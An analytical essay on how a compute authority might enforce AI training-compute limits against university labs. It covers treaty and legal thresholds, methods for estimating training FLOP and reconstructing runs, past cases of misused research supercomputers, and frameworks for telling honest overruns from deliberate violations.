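# Enforcing compute limits against academic labs: telling good-faith overruns from deliberate proliferation

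## What compute limits would require of a university lab

A compute limit either caps the computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model or sets a level above which the developer needs permission or takes on extra duties. Most writing on such limits concerns a few companies with very large data centers, but some proposed limits are low enough to affect universities that train models. A *compute authority*, meaning whatever body approves and polices large uses of AI chips, would sooner or later find that a respected research group had exceeded its *authorization*, the permission it held for a particular run. The authority would then have to determine whether the *overrun* was an honest miscalculation or cover for someone who means to build a restricted capability and pass it on.

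A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. To train a model, a developer repeatedly passes data through the network while software adjusts the weights to improve the output. One such process, from start to finish, is a *training run*. It produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The first and usually largest run is called pre-training. Later runs that adapt an existing model, such as fine-tuning, are called post-training. Using the finished model to answer questions does not change the weights and does not count as training.

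Compute limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. Thresholds come in powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times as much as 10^22. These figures count the total work in a run. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA's H100 chip performs 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and an *H100-equivalent* is that much capacity in any make of chip.

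Compute limits restrict the arithmetic used in training, even though the worry is about what models can do, because a developer can estimate the FLOP in a planned run beforehand. Nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, when containing it may be impossible, according to a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley on its own proposed thresholds. An authority can also count the chips, which depend on a few companies. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

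### Where the chips come from

A university group has roughly three ways to get such chips. It can buy a cluster with grant money, apply for time on a national supercomputer, or rent by the hour from a cloud company. MIRI estimates that a well-funded university lab's cluster has about 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. This estimate comes from a footnote and is not based on a survey, so it is best treated as an order of magnitude.

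At full rated speed, sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to perform 10^24. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A lab can also rent chips. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run would cost around a million dollars, and at the same rate a 10^22 run costs about ten thousand. Sixty-four rented H100s could finish the smaller run in under two days. So a lab that could never reach 10^24 FLOP on its own machines can pass 10^22 with a modest cloud budget, without attracting much notice outside the group.

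### What the law now covers

No authority now licenses academic training runs in general. The laws in force either apply only to training runs that use far more compute than ordinary academic work or regulate something other than training itself.

A reader commenting on MIRI's post compared the thresholds in two laws, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning, in California's frontier-model law, SB 53. A 16-chip cluster would need about twenty years to reach the European threshold and two hundred to reach the Californian one. An ordinary lab would therefore stay below both, but a national facility running 10,000 H100s at full speed would pass 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days.

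Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model (one that handles a wide range of tasks competently) above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its provider takes on further duties. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. The recitals, which are explanatory and non-binding, extend similar relief to general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. On this reading, a lab that trained a very large model and kept the weights on its own servers would have no additional duties.

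Publishing a model may take a lab outside the EU AI Act's research exemption. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding (2026), who first posted their argument in June 2025, point out that Article 2(6) covers only "putting into service", which means supplying a system for its first use, including in-house use, and not "placing on the market". A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. They argue that uploading weights to a public repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, therefore falls outside the exemption, even though the main machine-learning conferences encourage authors to do this. An open-source license gives only partial cover, because the Act's open-source exemptions leave out high-risk systems and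 models with systemic risk. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules run up to €15 million, and universities can be liable.

The argument depends on the meaning of "commercial". Under EU guidance on product law, that turns on how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions, and charities and hobbyists who do so only occasionally are exempt. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and that many high-risk uses are in public bodies, so exempting every non-commercial actor would leave it with little effect. Their argument is persuasive for a ministry that deploys a benefits system but less so for a doctoral student who posts weights alongside a paper, and no court has ruled on the point. Wernick and Meding think research organizations are an unlikely priority for enforcement, and they worry more about university lawyers who advise against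 releasing anything. They put the chance that the Act will influence research at over 50 percent, but they base this on an analogy with European data-protection law, which is weak support for a numerical estimate. One workaround they offer is to publish only the weights, rather than a working system with an interface, since the high-risk duties apply to systems.

However that dispute ends, releasing a model triggers the European obligations. A group that trains a model but doesn't release it has few obligations, whereas under a true compute limit it would need permission to train.

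The United States has restricted access to chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued an interim final rule on *remote access*, which in practice means renting chips in someone else's data center. The rule took effect on November 19, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to or for companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold is about 758 H100-equivalents, added up across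 linked data centers.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries besides Macau. Most of the legal commentary refers to "companies" from those places, but Holland & Knight also uses "entities", which would more easily cover a Chinese university.

A lab in Chicago or Zurich that rents 64 chips is far below the trigger, but the rule may still affect it. Katten explains that the control applies beyond the direct customer to anyone who trains models for a company in a restricted country or provides models to one. The cloud provider's compliance staff would therefore need to consider whether a lab's joint project with a Chinese firm is covered. If a data center's operator cannot answer such questions, its supplier is presumed to have known of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*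 (2026) notes that chips already installed can come under the control if their use changes. The same rule requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. A Brazilian or Singaporean university that orders its own cluster would ordinarily need a license, which BIS would decide on case by case.

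The remote-access control has no specific exemption for research. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies one notable exception, for commercial recommender systems, which rank products and posts. WilmerHale also doubts the control's legal basis. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill that would give it the authority to regulate this, which Congress has not passed.

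None of this limits training itself. A tenant with 758 H100s, the trigger threshold, could complete a 10^24 run in about fifteen days, and the new data-center control would apply only if a restricted company were behind the tenant. The rule also removed an earlier control on exporting certain model weights, which was part of a Biden-era framework that BIS had already said it would not enforce.

### A permit procedure on paper

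Permits for training runs exist only in proposals. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They believe that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops its development, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist. The draft is useful here because it gives specific numbers and a specific procedure.

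Anyone may train without asking below the *Monitored Threshold* of 10^22 FLOP. Runs between that and the *Strict Threshold* of 10^24 FLOP need prior approval and monitoring. The draft prohibits training above the Strict Threshold, apart from special exemptions. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. This is aimed at the many large models whose weights are already public. Nobody can recall them, but a treaty can forbid large modifications.

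Suppose a professor wants to train a language model at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about five weeks at full speed. Her government, as the party to the treaty, must report the run before it starts to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's compute authority. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of total FLOP. The authority's staff get supervised, logged access to the data, on site or through a secure channel, and the authority can refuse the run if that access is insufficient. The staff also agree in advance on a set of small changes the lab may make during the run.

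Next come the inspectors. Representatives of both the United States and China, physically present at the facility, must approve in writing before training begins, and either side can refuse or demand modifications. They check that the code uses only methods on a "Whitelist" of approved techniques. They may not carry off data or storage devices. During the run the authority may ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained weights, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. When a government discovers a run that skipped all this, it must report and halt the run, which can resume only with the authority's approval. (The draft also presumes that an unauthorized run over the limits aims at superintelligence, a harsh starting point for a careless lab.)

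The Whitelist may restrict academic work more than the FLOP limit does. The purpose of a project is often to develop a new training method, and under Article IV a new method disqualifies any run above 10^22 FLOP until the authority lists it. Article IV sets no deadline for that decision, which matters to researchers on three-year grants.

The draft limits hardware separately. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this number partly so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident, but it is almost exactly the size of the university cluster. Chips can count as a set just by being close together. One of their examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, so three research groups with one server each could jointly exceed the threshold without ever connecting their machines. Each country would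 have 120 days to find and consolidate such clusters. Transfers would need approval and 14 days' notice, and broken chips would count as working until the authority certified their destruction. A university might have to give up its server room and use its own chips remotely in a larger center. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very onerous, since cloud users already work that way.

### How far the proposals differ

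The MIRI draft is among the stricter proposals for an international AI agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four name thresholds, while the others concentrate on verification and leave the thresholds open. The four are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: a "pause button" scheme by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their speed limits into H100-equivalents.

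| Proposal | Permission or monitoring from | Prohibition above | Hardware oversight from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | not specified | 10^25 FLOP | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100-equivalents |

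The proposals' thresholds for permission or monitoring differ by a factor of a thousand, as do their thresholds for prohibition. Under Miotti's or Aguirre's numbers, a professor with 16 chips would never deal with the authority, and the limits would concern only users of big national machines. Under the MIRI numbers, individual departments would have to apply for permission. How often an authority encountered academic overruns would therefore depend heavily on which figure the negotiators chose.

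What the limits would require of a university lab would also depend on the date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. An authority that began with a threshold of 10^25 and lowered it at that pace to keep covering the same abilities would reach 10^22 in a little over six years. MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster. Even a generous limit might therefore come to restrict university labs unless algorithmic progress slowed.

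### Academics as a named risk

Some designers of these regimes already have academics in mind. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) names three kinds of actor who might break a ban on AI research: secret state projects, established and mostly law-abiding developers, and "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers" who may have ideological motives. He thinks the academics are likely to make progress slowly or through some new paradigm, "if at all".

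The argument for monitoring university labs is that good ideas can take little hardware to develop. Scher reports an analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations took less than 8 H100-equivalents of capacity to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100-equivalents is half the MIRI draft's hardware limit, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of its Monitored Threshold. A limit on compute alone would miss that work, so the draft also restricts certain research outright.

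Practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the value of several of the most important innovations changes with the scale of training. A researcher acting in good faith therefore has a respectable reason to repeat a promising small result at ten times the scale. A deliberate proliferator would need to do the same, so the size of the run will not distinguish the two.

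### Objections and replies

The most common complaint, which MIRI largely accepts, is that FLOP is a poor proxy for danger. The known scaling laws relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, not to its ability to do harm, and they assume that algorithms and data stay fixed. MIRI replies that a limit on abilities can take effect only once the abilities exist. That is a good reason to use some measure available in advance, but it does not establish where the limit should be. MIRI calls its own Strict Threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence.

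Others object that the MIRI numbers are too low. Some openly available models already exceed the Strict Threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the commenter who listed the European and Californian figures warned that regulators do not even regard this level as the frontier. MIRI responds that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. The commenter also suspected that political feasibility, more than safety analysis, had set the legal numbers, and MIRI agreed. For universities, the main problem is the lower threshold. Scher and colleagues say that models trained at around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, but a professor at five times that level would need inspectors from two governments present. They argue that monitoring this band shows the authority how fast algorithms are improving despite the ban. Whether that information is worth the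 burden depends on how likely a sudden jump in efficiency is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

A regime that tracks chips, reads training code and keeps lists of researchers could also threaten academic freedom and serve a repressive government well. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of the draft could be abused, and they call research restrictions "normally a bad idea". But they argue that an uncontrolled race would concentrate far more power, perhaps in ten people or fewer, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear publications. They think narrow scope and shared control would reduce the danger of abuse. The comparison with an uncontrolled race will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, since others will see the restrictions as a certain harm accepted to prevent a speculative one.

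It is unclear whether anyone could enforce a limit this small. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, but is somewhat reassured that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outside observers can mostly detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, below which detection gets much harder. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test of satellite imagery, the classifier caught every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, the smallest of which was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

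This last objection is weaker against universities than it looks. Inspectors can find a computer science department without satellites, its chip purchases leave sales records, and its researchers usually want to publish. Scher points out that inspectors could read the literature for signs of forbidden work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does for nuclear science. A group acting in good faith will tend to leave such evidence routinely, but someone deliberately hiding a run would try not to, and might well succeed on a cluster this small.

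## Establishing what was run and what was authorized

When a compute authority learns from a published paper or a chip seller's records that a university group may have trained beyond its authorization, it must establish whether an overrun happened before it asks why. To do this, it must determine what the authorization allowed on the day training began, reconstruct the run, calculate the difference between the two, and state how far off the result could be. Honest people can differ by a factor of two at several points in this process, even though the arithmetic is easy.

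### What the authorization allowed

Under the MIRI draft, the approval procedure would have produced most of the documents that define the authorization. The authority would also need any later order to pause and any agreement between the parties about the finished model. It has to work from the versions in force at the time. If both sides amended a January plan in March, for example, it can't fairly hold the lab to the January version after that.

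Article IV of the draft requires an estimate of the FLOP but does not make that estimate a cap or set a tolerance. If the professor who reported 5 × 10^22 FLOP finishes at 6 × 10^22, she is still far below the Strict Threshold. She could say that her estimate was honest but wrong, and the authority could say that she did a larger run than the inspectors approved. Writing a maximum, a tolerance and a counting method into every authorization would prevent this dispute. If the authority has not specified a counting method, the fairest is probably the one the lab used for its estimate, because the inspectors approved that figure.

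### Two estimates of the same run

One method estimates training compute from the model, by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) by the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model reads), and then by 6. The 6 comes from the reasoning in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass through the network. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes twice as much compute, for a total of six operations per parameter per token. The formula ignores attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which typically took less than 10 percent of the compute in the GPT-3 models.

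Apertus, a language model from a publicly funded Swiss consortium that includes the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, makes a good test. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than six times the Strict Threshold, so academics have already trained well above it. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10^24 from a more detailed count, which is 7 percent higher. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports a similar gap of about 9 percent for a large model, with 6.3 × 10^23 by detailed count and 5.76 × 10^23 by the formula. The formula should therefore be accurate to within roughly 10 percent if the parameter and token counts are right.

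The other estimate starts from the hardware. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it out as training time in seconds, times the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times *utilization*, the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. MIRI's calculation for 16 H100s assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak to about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, and 50 percent utilization:

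16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization the answer changes a good deal:

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days

So an inspector who knows only that sixteen H100s were busy for twelve days cannot tell whether the lab passed the Monitored Threshold.

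Utilization is the weakest part of the estimate. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 on H100 clusters, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), which supports the 40 percent figure for a skilled team with a large budget. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* suggests 30 percent as a baseline, and smaller teams may do worse. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model that took about 250,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's older A100s. It gives a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP from measured speeds, which is about 20 percent of the chips' rated peak. An authority that assumed 40 percent would have overestimated the team's total compute by a factor of two, and by a factor of five for the later fine-tuning stages, where utilization stayed well below 10 percent.

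The authority can check the two methods against each other. The main Apertus run used around 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU, or AI chip, working for one hour), on chips with the same rated peak as an H100. The detailed count of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP therefore implies 32 percent utilization, which is plausible. If the figure were 8 percent, the authority would want to know what else the chips were doing. The explanation could be ordinary, such as slow code, crashed jobs, testing or other people's work, but it could also be an undisclosed second model. A figure above 100 percent would mean that some of the training ran on other machines, or at a lower precision than the lab reported.

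An authority should expect to receive both numbers from the start, because researchers tend to publish the figure based on the model, while the computing center has the chip-hours. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), for instance, uses the formula throughout rather than measured GPU time, so that differences in implementation do not affect its comparisons.

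### What goes into the total

Even the meaning of "one operation" is open to dispute. SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 11 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) uses the standard formula to put its training compute at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) lists 9.9 × 10^22, about half. The lower figure is consistent with counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of two. Near the threshold, this choice determines whether a model needs approval. The Apertus paper lists a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 0.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but the standard formula gives 1.5 × 10^22, so the model needs approval only if the pair counts as two operations. MIRI's definition of an H100-equivalent counts it as two, which supports the higher figure, but a lab that submitted the lower one could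 cite published practice.

Chips can also perform more arithmetic than the model strictly needs. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. In the attention code that *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) describes, this recomputation raises the backward pass from 2 to 2.5 times the compute of the forward pass, which adds about 17 percent to that component's total. Inspectors can make a different error by multiplying by the wrong parameter count. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so *UberWeb* counts only the parameters active for each token.

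**Precision.** Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. The MIRI draft counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. Sixteen H100s that train in 8-bit for ten days, at MIRI's 50 percent utilization, perform about 1.4 × 10^22 operations. A researcher who halved that to get a 16-bit equivalent would wrongly believe she was under the threshold. The draft's definition gives no rate for converting 32-bit operations to 16-bit equivalents. The effect can be large, as *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) shows with an estimate for a model from the language-technology firm Tilde. At peak speed, 2 million GPU-hours on the European supercomputer LUMI come to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the Strict Threshold, but 3.4 × 10^23 in 32-bit, which is below it.

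**Failed and restarted runs.** Large runs crash often. During the Apertus training, the average time between failures was a few hours, so the team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale, and a crash lost at most that much work. The 6-million-hour figure leaves out failures, downtime and the time spent loading weights. The team estimates that a repeat with everything working would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours. The final model learned nothing from discarded steps, so a limit meant to track a model's abilities should leave them out. But a run abandoned halfway also leaves weights behind. It makes sense to count every step that led to a surviving set of weights, and to list the rest separately with evidence that the lab discarded it.

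Before a main run, researchers usually do a hyperparameter search, training many small models to choose settings such as the learning rate. Forty trials of 3 × 10^20 FLOP each add up to 1.2 × 10^22, although no single trial comes near the threshold. The MIRI draft includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" in its definition of a training run, but doesn't define "large-scale". A careful student could easily add up the wrong runs.

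**Models that someone else trained.** The MIRI draft counts only the compute used in the new run, not the compute that trained the original model. Otherwise, anyone who fine-tuned Apertus for an afternoon would start above the Strict Threshold. Under this rule, a group could train the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on about 24 billion more tokens before it needed approval. A group that relied on the name of a training stage could still look up the wrong limit. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes 1.5 million GPU-hours of "continued pretraining" on the 70B model, roughly 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 percent utilization, but the draft would treat this as post-training, which has a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

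In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The team behind the small Apertus models used 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP running the teacher to produce material for the small models, more than it used to train either of the two smallest. Running a finished model is not training, so on a literal reading this compute does not count, but an authority might reasonably want it declared.

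Supercomputer centers award time to projects, and a project may include dozens of people. *Apertus 1.5* reports about 2 million GPU-hours of production training, while the project's allocation was 9 million. The reported figure omits post-training, evaluation, idle time and ablations, which are test runs that change one ingredient at a time. Treating the whole allocation as a single run would therefore overstate the main training more than fourfold. Counting each user's jobs separately would understate it if three students each ran a stage of the same model. The better unit is the chain of checkpoints, regardless of who submitted the jobs.

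### The records and who holds them

| Record | Who holds it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | Computing center or department administrators | Which account used how many chips, and when |
| Allocation award | Funder or computing center, and the project leader | How much chip time the project had, and for what purpose |
| Cloud bill | Cloud provider and the university's finance office | Type of chip and hours rented |
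| Checkpoints | The lab, often on the center's storage | Number of parameters, and usually the training step reached |
| Training code and logs | The lab | Precision, tokens per step, restarts |

The center's and the cloud provider's records are more reliable on chip-hours because the lab does not write them, but only the lab's own files give the token count. An auditor needs to know that one long training run can appear in the log as many separate jobs. On Alps, the supercomputer that trained Apertus, jobs could last at most 48 hours and each one queued the next, so a 90-day run would appear as at least 45 jobs.

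An authority can learn a fair amount without opening anyone's research data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers largely already have the non-confidential information needed to determine what type of work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training or running a finished model, and how much compute it has used. They propose that providers keep such records and verify customers' activities. An authority could use this information to detect an undeclared run, but someone would have to read the code to determine whether a lab had stuck to its approved method.

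Chips might eventually report their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes designs that would produce verifiable reports of the compute used while keeping the model and data private. Protection against tampering remains an open problem, and the designs are intended for frontier developers, not academics. Repeating part of the training, an option in Article VII of the MIRI draft, is more practical for a disputed university run. Inspectors could rerun the declared training from one saved checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

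### The excess and its margin of error

Suppose the professor has a firm cap of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The scheduler log shows that her 16 H100s were in use for 100 days, and she trained in 16-bit. At 30 to 45 percent utilization, the hardware estimate is 4.1 to 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so on this evidence alone she may not have exceeded the cap. Her last checkpoint shows a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6.3 × 10^22 after adding 10 percent for what it omits. The 5.8 × 10^22 figure implies 42 percent utilization, which is plausible.

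The authority can now report an excess of between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 15 to 27 percent, together with the counting method and any items still in dispute. Even the low estimate is above the cap, so the finding should survive a challenge. If the estimates had straddled the cap, the authority should have asked for better records rather than use the midpoint.

### Known cases of unauthorized computing

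In two well-documented cases, people misused research computers to mine bitcoin, a digital currency earned by performing huge numbers of calculations. Investigators did not need a precise count of operations in either case, because no amount of mining was allowed. An academic overrun is harder to establish, because the group may be doing exactly the kind of work it has permission to do, but more of it than it was authorized to do.

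In the American case, the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the National Science Foundation (NSF) received reports that a researcher was mining bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. According to NSF OIG's *OIG SAR 50* (2014), he used more than $150,000 worth of computer time to produce bitcoins then worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He said he was running tests, but both universities found that they had authorized no such tests, and both reported that he might have tried to conceal what he was doing. He lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended him from all federal funding.

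Six months later, the investigators concluded in NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report* (2014) that they did not have enough evidence to establish criminal intent. They recommended barring him for three years, recovering the cost of the computer time and treating the bitcoins as income from the grant. The bitcoins turned out to be worth far more than the computing. An auction returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018).

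The Russian case took place at the nuclear weapons center in Sarov, a closed city east of Moscow. The supercomputer there normally stays offline. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) reports that staff were caught after they connected it to the internet, and that the center handed them to the Federal Security Service. ForkLog's *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for ‘Bitcoin Mining Plot’* quotes the center's press service, which described an "unsanctioned attempt" to use its computers for private purposes.

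Accounts of what the staff ran do not quite agree. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) refers to an attempt to mine on one of the supercomputers. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) cites the court's press service, which described mining on unused work computers over the institute's local network. Court materials put the damage at $17,700 for activity mostly at night between May and September 2017.

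The court fined Denis Baykov 450,000 rubles, about $7,000, and gave Andrei Shatokhin a four-year suspended sentence. It fined Andrey Rybkin 200,000 rubles and sent him to a penal colony for three years. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) gives his term as three years and three months. The loss was about an eighth of the loss in the American case. But Rybkin was also convicted of illegal access to computer information and spreading a harmful virus, at a site that designs nuclear weapons, so the size of the loss cannot have been the main consideration.

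## Sorting violations by blame and by danger

Once the authority knows how far a run went over its limit, it has to judge culpability and hazard. *Culpability* is how much blame the lab deserves, given what it knew, intended and hid, and how careful it was. *Hazard* is the harm that the run or the finished model could do, regardless of what anyone intended. Both are high in the worst cases, but they differ often enough that the authority should record them separately instead of using a single scale from innocent to dangerous.

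If two groups run the same code on the same data, they get models with much the same abilities, even if one wants to publish a conference paper and the other has a buyer for the model. Suppose one lab miscounts its compute, trains a model on a large collection of virology data at six times its compute cap, and posts the weights on a public site the same evening. A second lab deliberately skips its permit application to meet a deadline, trains a model that translates medieval Latin, and keeps the weights on a locked server. The second lab is more to blame, but the first lab's violation is probably more dangerous.

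To rate a violation's danger, the authority would look at the model: how much compute went into it, which data and methods the lab used, what the model can do when inspectors test it, and who has copies. Copies matter most after a run has finished, because inspectors can seal a file on one server but nobody can recall one from the internet. The number of FLOP over the limit is a poor guide on its own. A model trained with ordinary methods at 6 × 10^22 FLOP adds little danger when anyone can already download models trained with more than fifty times as much compute, but a new training method could matter even at 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

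The hazard rating determines how quickly the authority must act and what should happen to the weights. The culpability rating mainly affects the penalty and whether the authority should trust the lab with another run.

### Why organizations and people break rules

Interviews with American inspectors and managers in the late 1970s revealed three of regulators' long-held informal theories about why organizations break rules. The *amoral calculator* breaks a rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The *political citizen* usually obeys the law but will defy a rule it considers unreasonable. The *incompetent organization* means to comply but fails through bad management. These theories suggest deterring the calculator, negotiating with the citizen, and educating the incompetent organization. The wrong remedy can do harm. A well-meaning but disorganized firm may respond to threats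 by hiding its mistakes, and training does not remove a calculator's incentive to break the rules.

All three could occur in a university. A group racing a rival to publish might decide that an unlicensed run is worth the risk, while a professor might believe that the Monitored Threshold is absurdly low and say so in public as she exceeds it. The most common case would probably be a doctoral student who manages the chips in a lab where nobody keeps a running total. The timing of an objection helps to distinguish a principled one from an excuse. An objection that the lab put in writing before the run should count for much more than one its lawyer raises later, because managers who broke a rule to save money sometimes convince themselves afterwards that the rule was unreasonable.

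Scholz (1997), who had devised the typology with Robert Kagan, later listed evidence against the view that all violators are calculators. American workplaces become safer after the federal safety agency penalizes them, but the size of the penalty has little effect. Cooperative enforcement also reduces injuries more than deterrence does. This is decent evidence about ordinary employers but weaker evidence about proliferators, because factory managers, unlike deliberate proliferators, aren't trying to cause the harm that the rules are meant to prevent.

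Pearce and Tombs (1990), in *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, rejected on both logical and empirical grounds the view that corporations are mostly political citizens prone to incompetence, and that agencies should therefore act as consultants instead of police. They were writing about business, but universities are at least as likely to receive the same lenient treatment.

These theories describe organizations, but a particular person started the run. For individuals, hospitals and airlines use a scheme called *just culture*, which tries to separate errors that call for better systems from conduct that calls for discipline. David Marx, its best-known advocate in medicine, explains the categories in *Conversation With David Marx, JD*, an interview with the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Human error* is inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit without noticing.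 *At-risk behavior* is a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is acceptable, such as skipping the second check of a patient's identity because time is short. *Reckless behavior* is conscious disregard for safety. In a lab, a student might mistype the number of training tokens (error), estimate the total from memory because the last three runs stayed under the cap (at-risk), or ignore an alert that the run has passed the cap (reckless).

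SKYbrary's *Safety and Justice*, an aviation guide, divides error further. In a slip or lapse, someone forgets a step or does something unintentionally. In a mistake, someone intentionally follows the wrong procedure. A student who forgets to set the stopping point has had a lapse. One who plans a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on an older model, unaware that the run counts as post-training, which has a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, has made a mistake. The mistake can easily look deliberate, because the lab's logs will show that the run went as planned.

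Just-culture practitioners often apply a *substitution test*. They ask whether another competent person with the same training, information and pressures might well have done the same thing. If so, blaming this one achieves little. A compute authority could compare the lab with another competent group that had the same software and guidance. A lab that counted a multiplication and the following addition as one operation would pass, since published papers do the same, but a lab that left its chips training for an extra month would not. Because the test measures conduct against common practice, everyone passes if the whole field is careless. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the violation was.

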